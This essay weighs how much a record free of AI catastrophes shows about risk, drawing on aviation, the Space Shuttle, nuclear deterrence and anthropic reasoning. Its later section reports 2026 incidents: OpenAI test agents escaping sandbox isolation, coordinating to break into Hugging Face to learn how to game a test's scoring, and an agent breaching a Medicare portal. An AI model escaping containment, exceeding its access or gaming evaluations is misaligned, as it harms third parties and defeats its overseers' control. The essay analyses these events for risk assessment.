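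Winkler and colleagues argue that taking the upper bound is not always the safe response to this uncertainty, and they give an example from Smith's own family. His newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The test had never given a false positive, so its false-positive rate had to be estimated from zero events. The rule of three's upper bound for that rate put Casey's chance of having the disorder below 2 percent. The best estimate, which drew on what experts knew about the test, put it at about 5 percent. The upper bound therefore made the danger to her look almost three times smaller than the best estimate did.

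The same ambiguity affects AI rules. A law looks useless if the remaining risk is given a cautiously high estimate, but well worth its cost if the baseline risk is. Quigley and colleagues also point out that combining bounds makes the result more extreme, because each bound adds its own pessimism. Breitung and Maes add that counting zero failures as one gives nearly the same answer for a system that has failed and one that hasn't, which leads to money being spent in the wrong places.

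### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from the common requirement that an airliner's critical systems have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

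Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, and then sees it run for some time without failure, should give even odds that it will run at least as long again. To give even odds of a further billion failure-free hours, they would need to have already seen a billion, which would take a single machine about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, a person with no other information about AI would see eleven quiet months under SB 53 as even odds of at least eleven more.

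When a system has to run without failing for longer than anyone can test it, confidence in it has to come from something other than testing. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that should typically run for a million hours before failing, but that engineers can test for only a thousand. The engineers would essentially have to believe before the test began that the system met the million-hour target. Testing also tends to find the faults that cause failures most often first. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

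A construction method's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we had no opinion about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short of the required standard. Littlewood and Strigini regard even this as optimistic, because it assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones. Ten uneventful releases from an AI company are weaker evidence still, because a model can have a serious flaw without causing a disaster.

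A 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, judged that the basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far longer tests, but those tests are convincing only if the simulation is faithful. The follow-up also corrected readers who thought the original paper had set a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. One way around the limit is to avoid relying on any single piece of software. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which forced them to provide a separate backup.

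### Self-driving cars

Cars look like an easier case because people crash them so often. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Using the equation behind the rule of three, Kalra and Paddock found that self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

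| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

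Showing that the cars are 20 percent better takes forty times as many miles as showing that they are no worse, and the hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive them. Showing a 5 percent improvement takes 215 billion miles. All of these comparisons take fewer miles for more common failures, such as reported crashes, which number about 170 for every death.

Critics have called the hundred-car fleet arbitrary. On an engineers' mailing list, Derek Jones called the 400-year calculation "just silly", because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify letting cars onto the roads in large numbers, and by the time 100,000 of them are driving, somebody has already made that decision. AI models likewise reach millions of users before anyone has a long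 record of how they behave with them.

Other evidence can reduce the number of quiet years needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) used a Bayesian method that gives the manufacturer some credit for what is known before road tests begin. In one example, this cut the fatality-free miles needed from 275 million to 69 million. But if 43 people had died in the tests, the same prior beliefs would have required 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods.

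Real cars have since covered much of this distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, too few to tell a safe fleet from a lucky one. Serious crashes are much more common. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death over the same miles on similar roads, while its cars had about three, or 95 percent fewer. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

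The comparison has limits. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and in Austin, where the sample was small, the Institute found a crash rate 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. But more driving can improve the answer, because crashes keep happening and can be compared with the human rate.

### Flights, reactors and chats

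This kind of measurement depends on *exposure*, the amount of activity in which a catastrophe could have happened. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year. Nuclear power has much less exposure, but Escobar Rangel and Lévêque still had data on thousands of reactor-years and ten meltdowns. For AI, the obvious unit is one developer operating for one year, and there are few developers.

Even the twelve companies with published safety policies might not amount to twelve separate trials. Suppose each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independent of the others. The chance of a quiet year would be 0.9^12, or 28 percent, so a quiet year would be real evidence that the risk was lower. Now suppose they all train their models in similar ways and rely on similar safeguards, so that a hidden flaw would affect all of them or none. In the extreme case, where they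 share a single 10 percent risk, the chance of a quiet year is 90 percent, and twelve companies provide no more information than one.

Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments with ordinary software in which different teams wrote separate versions of the same program, in the hope that one version would be right where another was wrong. The versions together were more reliable than one alone, but much less reliable than they would have been if they had failed independently. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard to handle, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

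Counting conversations instead of years gives the same bound, even though chatbots have answered billions of questions without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, three billion harmless chats over three years would put the risk below one in a billion per chat. At a billion chats a year, that allows up to one catastrophe a year on average. In general, *n* chats over *T* years give at most 3/*n* catastrophes per chat and *n*/*T* chats per year. Multiplying these gives at most 3/*T* catastrophes per year, because the number of chats cancels.

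The bound is worse if use is growing. If the number of chats doubles every year, next year will have about as many chats as all previous years combined, so having had no catastrophes so far is compatible with as many as three next year.

The same cancellation applies to air travel, but it matters less there. A passenger wants to know the risk of boarding one plane, and millions of safe flights are good evidence about that. But a legislator worried about an AI-assisted pandemic wants to know the chance of one happening anywhere this year, and a low average risk per chat does not make that chance low.

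Most chats with an AI model provide no useful evidence about the risk of catastrophe. A request for a soup recipe can't end in a biological attack, so a billion such requests don't show what would happen if a skilled terrorist asked for help. The relevant numbers are how often people have seriously attempted misuse and how often a model could have escaped control, and nobody has a good count of either. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that software tests predict reliability only if the test cases resemble real use, and that a program that is reliable for one user may not be for another.

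The chats also run on the same model. If a lock company fits the same lock to a million doors, a year without burglaries may mean that the lock is good, or that no burglar has yet found the trick that opens all of them. Checking another million doors doesn't help much, because until somebody finds the trick, each new door repeats the same test.

Aviation can measure the effect of a safety rule because it has accidents to count. If an industry has about 100 accidents a year and a new rule cuts them to 50, the improvement would be clear within a year, because chance alone typically moves the yearly total by only about ten. Halving a 10 percent yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is proportionally the same improvement, but detecting it would take the roughly 180 years calculated above. Engineers partly make up for scarce accident data by studying near misses, which are more common than disasters.

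Aviation also has the harder version of the problem whenever a manufacturer introduces a new aircraft. Strigini notes that regulators know from the statistics that most large airliners have had low accident rates. But they can't tell from those statistics whether the type awaiting approval will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

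## Could we simply have been lucky?

The Space Shuttle, a new type of craft, first flew in April 1981 and completed 24 missions without losing a crew. On the 25th, in January 1986, *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, begins with a disagreement inside NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

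Twenty-four safe shuttle flights were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate of the risk over the engineers'. Such a run had a 79 percent chance of happening if the engineers were right and a nearly 100 percent chance if the managers were, so it raised the odds in the managers' favour by a factor of less than 1.3. Feynman found that officials gave the run far more weight than that. They kept accepting known weaknesses because earlier flights had survived them, and the reviews before each launch gradually became less strict.

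*Challenger* was destroyed because the rubber O-rings in a joint of one of its solid-fuel boosters failed to seal. On earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past the rings or eroded them, which the design did not allow for. In one case, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights, so nobody could be sure that it would not be three times worse on the next one. Feynman compared the officials to someone playing Russian roulette who takes comfort from surviving the first shot.

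As with reactor meltdowns, a clean record can depend on what people agree to count as a failure. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as an engine failure. Engineers kept finding cracks in the Space Shuttle's turbine blades, and NASA came to count only a completely broken blade. By that definition, no Shuttle engine had ever failed.

*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) reports that NASA, looking back in 2011, estimated a 1 in 9 chance of disaster on each of the first nine shuttle flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. At those odds, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 7 percent, so NASA had been lucky. Those 24 flights were eleven times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under the later one, which means that someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would have moved away from the truth.

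The analysts already knew how both Shuttles had failed when they made these estimates, so the estimates are not independent proof of luck. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, calculated that the true risk just before *Challenger* was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have found. The final count of losses is a simpler check. NASA's *The Space Shuttle* lists 135 missions, and NASA's *Shuttle Fleet Left Mark in Space, Hearts* describes the two that ended in disaster, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. That is one loss in about 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39 percent if the engineers' figure had been.

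John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, said that "there was no way to know at the time". That is fair for the 1 in 10 figure, since the forecasts that Benjamin and colleagues collected from the early years ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. But NASA did know that its own engineers had doubts and that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, a rate that Feynman thought careful work might cut to slightly under 1 in 100.

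A run of safe flights did not make the Space Shuttle safer. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the accidents. In the late 1990s the risk rose after NASA followed a federal directive to stop using Freon when applying insulating foam to the fuel tank. The directive had a sensible purpose, but according to Benjamin and colleagues, more debris then struck the craft and the total risk went up by about 80 percent. No accident revealed the increased danger for another four years, until February 2003, when *Columbia* broke up on its return because foam had punctured its wing.

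### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. At the start of the nuclear age, many people feared that the world would soon destroy itself without a ban or international control (Avey, 2023). Conventional wars between nuclear-armed states have also been extremely rare.

The usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war is deterrence, the idea that a state will not attack if it expects nuclear retaliation. Defense Priorities, summarising the political scientist Robert Jervis, says that nuclear war is always possible, but the prospect is so terrible that leaders avoid it. Kenneth Waltz went further, arguing that more countries with nuclear weapons might mean more peace. Truthout quotes his claim that "where nuclear capabilities emerge, so, too, does stability", and compares it to the optimism of a man who has jumped off a 100-storey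 building and notices, floor after floor, that nothing bad has happened yet.

The comparison assumes that disaster is coming, which Waltz denied. *What Are the Odds* (2018) frames the dispute as whether we survived the Cold War because deterrence made war very unlikely or mainly through good luck. Waltz debated the spread of nuclear weapons in a joint book with Scott Sagan, who had earlier examined accidents in the nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Sagan was much less confident that the organisations in charge of the weapons would keep avoiding disaster.

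Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, objects that defenders of nuclear deterrence never say how likely it is to fail. In *How risky is nuclear optimism?*, Hellman (2011) proposed that Congress ask the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to estimate the risk. Engineers make such estimates for reactors by listing the chains of events that could lead to an accident and working out the chance of each link. Hellman says the method needs adapting because international crises vary in severity, whereas a cooling pump either works or doesn't. He searched the literature and asked experts but found no study that estimated how often deterrence should be expected to fail. He questions how anyone can reject the alternatives as too risky without such an estimate.

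The arithmetic of quiet records gives part of the answer. The table assumes that the risk of nuclear war is the same every year.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one war in the next 90 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 85% | 16% |
| 1% | 44% | 60% |
| 3% | 8% | 94% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

The first row is the example Hellman and Dupuy discuss in an exchange of letters. Even a risk of one in 500 a year adds up to almost one in six over the lifetime of a child born today. The record is very strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent. But it is quite consistent with a yearly risk of 1 percent, at which the same child would be more likely than not to experience a nuclear war.

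A peaceful outcome is also weak evidence of how dangerous a single crisis was. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "between one in three and even". *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler 2016), a warning against exaggerating threats, questions how serious the danger was. That is a reasonable question, but we can't answer it from the way the crisis ended, because even on Kennedy's estimate peace was at least as likely as war.

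### How close were the close calls?

The strongest evidence for luck comes from near misses during the quiet years. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the British think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list thirteen occasions between 1962 and 2002 when they believe somebody nearly used nuclear weapons. In November 1979 operators at NORAD, the North American air defence command, mistook a training tape for a real attack. The following June a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm there. In September 1983 a technical error set off a Soviet warning of incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be false. In 1995 Russian forces misidentified a research rocket.

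Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. In their account, individuals averted disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, later argued that political and military leaders have long acknowledged the role of luck but that scholars have not. *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) uses nuclear luck to explore the limits of what anyone can know about such catastrophes or do to control them.

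Bruno Tertrais argues that the world did not need luck. In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons were careful and responsible.

Some arithmetic supports Tertrais. If each of the thirteen incidents had independently carried a 50 percent chance of nuclear use, the probability of escaping all of them would have been about 1 in 8,000, so it is very unlikely that every one of them was that dangerous. But if each had carried a 10 percent chance, the probability would have been 25 percent, which is not remarkable. A few of them could still have been very dangerous.

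The two sides also disagree about what to credit when a careful officer prevents a disaster. Tertrais sees that care as evidence that the weapons are in safe hands. Lewis and colleagues point out that the officer was often ignoring procedures meant to keep everyone safe, and they ask how long such judgment can be relied on and whether it exists in every nuclear state. A defender of deterrence could reply that these officers were careful because they feared nuclear war, which is how deterrence is supposed to work. That is plausible for an officer watching a warning screen, but the same argument could be used to credit deterrence with almost any good outcome.

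All three explanations for the absence of AI catastrophes have counterparts in the debate over nuclear weapons. Waltz thought deterrence worked, while Hellman thought we may have been lucky. The political scientist John Mueller, whose 1988 article Lewis and colleagues cite, thought nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace, which implies that deterrence was unnecessary. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* expresses doubt that anyone can decide between such accounts, since historians still disagree about the causes even of a war that happened, the First World War.

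The parallel with nuclear deterrence isn't perfect, because nuclear weapons are both the danger and the supposed protection. A world without them could not have had a nuclear war, though it might have had another conventional world war, so it is even harder to know what would have happened without deterrence than what 2026 would have looked like without SB 53. But scholars of deterrence still disagree after 81 years and the declassification of many documents, while people arguing about AI laws have eleven months of one state's experience and the incident reports are confidential.

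### When nobody would be left to notice

People could study the Shuttle accidents and the nuclear false alarms afterwards, but nobody would be left to study a catastrophe that killed everyone. Anyone who looks back at history will therefore find that no such catastrophe has happened, however likely it was. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect, meaning that the conditions needed for someone to make an observation limit what that person can observe.

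*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) illustrates the effect with two civilisations. One watches for asteroids and deflects them. The other ignores them, and if an asteroid hits, nobody survives. Anyone in the careless civilisation who is alive to judge its policy will therefore find that it has worked.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that we underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would probably have left no one to observe them. Suppose an inhabited planet has a 50 percent chance of a huge volcanic eruption in each period, and intelligent life has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Of 100 such planets, on average 50 have an eruption in one period, and intelligent life survives on 5 of those. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, of which 5, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. The survivors across all 55 planets might conclude that the risk is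 about 9 percent per period, when it is really 50 percent.

More generally, if *P* is the chance of an eruption and *Q* the chance of surviving it, eruptions appear in the survivors' records at a rate of

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

This is lower than *P* whenever *Q* is below 1, and it falls to zero when *Q* is zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe us out.

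### Does survival count as evidence?

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts the calculation but rejects the conclusion, arguing that the calculation leaves out the evidence that the survivors exist at all. People on a very dangerous planet would probably have died out long ago.

Suppose there are a million of the dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50 percent per period, and a million of the safer ones, where it is 1 in 11. On both kinds, life has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods, only about 1,400 of the dangerous planets still have inhabitants, compared with about 391,000 of the safer ones. Of these inhabited planets, about 540 dangerous ones and 38,600 safer ones have had exactly one eruption. If the inhabitants of a planet find exactly one eruption in their past, and they began by thinking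 both kinds equally likely, they should now think they are about 72 times as likely to live on a safer planet as on a dangerous one.

Among planets that still have inhabitants, a record of one eruption is about four times as common on the dangerous kind, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But the safer planets are 281 times as likely to have inhabitants, which outweighs that effect. Combining the two gives a ratio of 72 in favor of the safer kind, exactly what it would be if eruptions never killed anybody. Thomas concludes that the observed frequency, over a long enough record, is a good guide to the true one.

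The inhabitants' survival is evidence about how often eruptions happen, even though they could never have observed their own extinction. People who believe in the anthropic shadow can object that survival is no evidence if extinction could not have been observed. Thomas compares this to fishing with a net with six-inch holes. Catching only big fish is then little evidence about whether the pond has small ones, but only because the size of the holes didn't depend on which fish were in the pond. The inhabitants' survival does depend on how often eruptions happen.

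Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She could have seen life there end, so everyone agrees that its survival is evidence for her that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything that Jill knows about its history. The only important difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how common eruptions are.

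Thomas acknowledges that the argument rests on contested choices about how to reason when you don't know which observer you are. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay that also defends the simple estimate, allows for "a high chance that I am missing something", since many clever people believe in the effect. But Thomas seems to have the stronger case. If the existence of survivors made a clean record worthless as evidence, our species' roughly 200,000 years of survival would not count against a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 from natural causes. Yet at that risk, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million.

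Most of the AI debate does not depend on who is right about the anthropic shadow. A catastrophe as California defines it could kill 51 people and leave billions alive. In the formula above, *Q* would then equal 1 and the rate in the survivors' records would equal *P*, so the anthropic shadow cannot hide a disaster of that kind. It could apply only to a catastrophe that might leave nobody able to look back, such as AI killing everyone. The Anthropic researcher put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 percent.

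Even there, the dispute makes little difference for now. A 10 percent chance over a decade is about 1 percent a year if spread evenly. Three years without a catastrophe would lower the odds that the risk is this high rather than zero by about 3 percent if Thomas is right, and not at all if Ćirković and colleagues are right.

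## What do the AI near misses of 2026 add?

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not, like the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War. AI had several near misses in 2026, and they provide evidence missing from a count of years without a catastrophe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, using isolated computers meant to keep each agent off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents had been getting round this isolation since May. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how far it had gone. They fixed the immediate problem and restarted the tests, and the agents got out again.

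METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 7 to 13 July. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that they could get it to accept answers obtained by cheating. They had assumed that the scoring would check their methods, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

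The agents gained high-level access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters and took credentials for its systems. In METR's timeline, the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then. OpenAI could not have stopped the attack, because it did not yet know about it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI worked out that the intruders were its own agents only after a security alert on 19 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

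### Medicare and the other published cases

Three weeks before the attack, on 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. After trying and failing to get unpublished data from another government body, the agent retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

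OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, but nobody there noticed the email until the next afternoon. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

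In September OpenAI published six more cases, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In early October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more would follow, but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). By 16 October the total was 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

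### The lawsuit and the harm

California alleges in its lawsuit of 16 November that OpenAI's poor security practices made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state wants a court to order changes, impose a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

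The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives some support for that. It reports that Anthropic has described similar escapes and that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But if the problem is that common, it was easier to foresee.

The damage was small, far below the legal thresholds. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face said the intrusion affected nothing its customers use apart from the five customer datasets. OpenAI nevertheless called the attack a "warning shot". It paused training on its newest models to improve security, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

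### How nuclear regulators use near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for quantifying near misses. In 1978, a review group recommended that it analyse "precursors", events that could have been the first steps of a serious accident. An inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident made a similar recommendation, and the NRC then set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

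For each event, analysts estimate the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside electricity while one of its emergency generators is broken. The analysts treat both as certain, then calculate the chance that enough of the remaining equipment would also have failed for the core to be damaged. If inspectors find a broken part but no emergency occurred, the analysts calculate how much the part raised the chance of core damage while it was broken. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets the minimum for a precursor at one in a million. An event at one in 10,000 or above is an "important" precursor.

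NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists seven important precursors between 2010 and 2012.

| Plant and date | What happened | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson, March 2010 | Fire, made worse by operators' mistakes | 4 in 10,000 |
| Browns Ferry, October 2010 | Failed valve that a cooling system would have needed in a fire | At least 1 in 10,000 |
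| Fort Calhoun, June 2011 | Badly modified electrical breakers, one of which caught fire | At least 1 in 10,000 |
| North Anna, August 2011 | Earthquake cut outside power while a backup pump was out of service | 3 in 10,000 |
| Wolf Creek, January 2012 | Electrical faults cut outside power | 5 in 10,000 |
| Byron, January 2012 | Equipment failures cut outside power | 1 in 10,000 |
| River Bend, May 2012 | Electrical fault stopped the normal cooling water | 3 in 10,000 |

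The NRC adds up the probabilities for a year and divides by the number of reactor-years. The probabilities of the seven events in these three years add up to at least 18 in 10,000. American plants ran for roughly 310 reactor-years over that period, so the seven events contributed a risk of about six in a million per reactor-year. If we knew only that no core had melted in those 310 reactor-years, we could not use the rule of three to rule out a risk of 1 percent per reactor-year, more than a thousand times higher.

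The near misses are so much more informative because engineers combine them with a detailed model of how a plant fails. If that model is too optimistic, as the industry's models have been before, the estimate will be too optimistic as well.

Near misses also show how long a danger can go unnoticed. Of the 90 precursors between 2009 and 2018 that involved faulty equipment or design, in 23 the fault had existed for at least ten years, and in nine of those it dated back to the plant's construction.

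Even data as good as these measure the remaining risk, not the baseline risk. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) finds no upward trend in precursors over ten years and takes this as a sign that the agency's oversight programmes "remain effective". They may well be, but the same trend would have appeared if the plants had been just as safe with less oversight. To learn whether a rule made the difference, we need to know what stopped each event from getting worse and whether that safeguard was there because of the rule.

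### How close did the AI incidents come?

To assess the Hugging Face attack as the NRC would, someone would have to estimate the probability that it would end in a catastrophe, given that hundreds of agents had already broken into another company. No one has an agreed estimate for this or any other AI incident. Reactor analysts can make such estimates because they know which pumps and generators stand between a power cut and a meltdown and how often each fails, but nobody has a comparable list of the steps by which a stolen password could lead to fifty deaths.

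The investigation could not supply one either. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher who took part, explains that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded how well the safeguards worked and how far the intrusion went.

The answer depends heavily on the missing number. California's complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators. Suppose there were exactly 80, independent of one another. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance that none would was over 99 percent. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, it was 45 percent. The absence of a catastrophe therefore favours 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 100 by a factor of only about two, even though a catastrophe was more likely than not at 1 in 100.

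The 80 incidents were surely not equally dangerous. Among the 74 nuclear precursors from 2015 to 2024, the two most serious account for about 65 percent of the total risk, so on average each carried nearly seventy times as much risk as one of the others. If AI incidents are similar, most of the risk came from one or two of them, and the Hugging Face attack is an obvious candidate.

### Which explanation do they favour?

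Near misses are more common when the danger is high, so they count against the view that the rules were unnecessary. How they affect the view that the rules are effective depends on what the rules prevent. If the rules keep agents from escaping, near misses should be rare, but if they only keep escapes from turning into disasters, near misses should stay common.

Suppose a high risk produces a serious near miss in six years out of ten, and a low risk in one year out of ten. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and each explanation again starts with a probability of 33 percent.

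| After one year with a serious near miss | Effective | Unnecessary | Lucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| If effective rules would prevent near misses | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| If effective rules would only stop near misses from getting worse | 46% | 8% | 46% |

The incidents weaken the view that regulation is unnecessary. They count most against the version that says models could not evade their developers' control. They also count against the version that relies on companies' voluntary care, because OpenAI's care failed in several places at once.

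California's law is meant at least partly to act early, since its frameworks must cover models that evade oversight inside a company. Both the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack happened while that law and the EU's duties were in force, though the EU could not yet impose fines. So the incidents count against any claim that the rules were keeping AI systems under control. Supporters may be right that there would have been more or worse incidents without the rules, but the incidents that happened are not evidence for that.

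It is harder to say whether luck or safeguards kept the damage small. The alert on 19 July led OpenAI to shut down the agents in its own systems, and some agents refused to join the attack, writing in their reasoning that it was unethical. But the isolation failed, and the monitoring that would have caught the agents was not running on this test. Much of the rest depended on what the agents happened to target. Those at Hugging Face were looking for the scoring rules for a test, and the Australian portal held statistics. Forlini suggests that a similar breach could hit a bank or a hospital.

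### Were they only badly run tests?

Sceptics can explain all this without supposing that AI is very dangerous. OpenAI ran its models without the safeguards it uses in its public products. In a later experiment, the standard ChatGPT set-up cut the models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

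The test contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter called the test a significant cause in its own right and wanted it retired. On this reading, the attack happened because a company gave hacking agents impossible tasks and did not watch them, the failure that Gyges also blamed.

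The trouble with this argument is that careless supervision is part of the baseline risk, and one of the richest AI companies was this careless even with rules in force. Nuclear regulators still count an event as a precursor when carelessness contributed to it. Of the 90 precursors that involved faulty equipment or design, the NRC traced 31 to inadequate procedures and 21 to poor systems for correcting known problems.

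The sceptical reading also explains the Medicare breach poorly. That agent too lacked the usual safeguards, but it was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test. And even a hundredfold improvement can still leave break-ins when a company runs agents billions of times. If a model broke into something once in every ten million runs, a hundredfold cut would still leave about two break-ins in two billion runs.

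The sceptics have a stronger case about the size of the harm. Breaking into a company that shares AI models is far less serious than killing fifty people, and an agent that is trying to pass a test has no reason to kill anyone. It can still do damage by accident, as when the agents' heavy traffic knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services on 4 July. OpenAI also warns that other people may use comparable models for deliberate attacks. But someone who always thought that models would sometimes escape, and that escapes would almost never cause mass casualties, has seen little in 2026 to change their mind.

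### Why counting incidents misleads

The yearly count of published incidents is an unreliable test of whether the rules work, because it could easily rise while the danger was falling. Suppose the true number of incidents drops from 100 a year to 60, while companies go from finding and reporting 20 percent of them to 80 percent. The published count would rise from 20 to 48.

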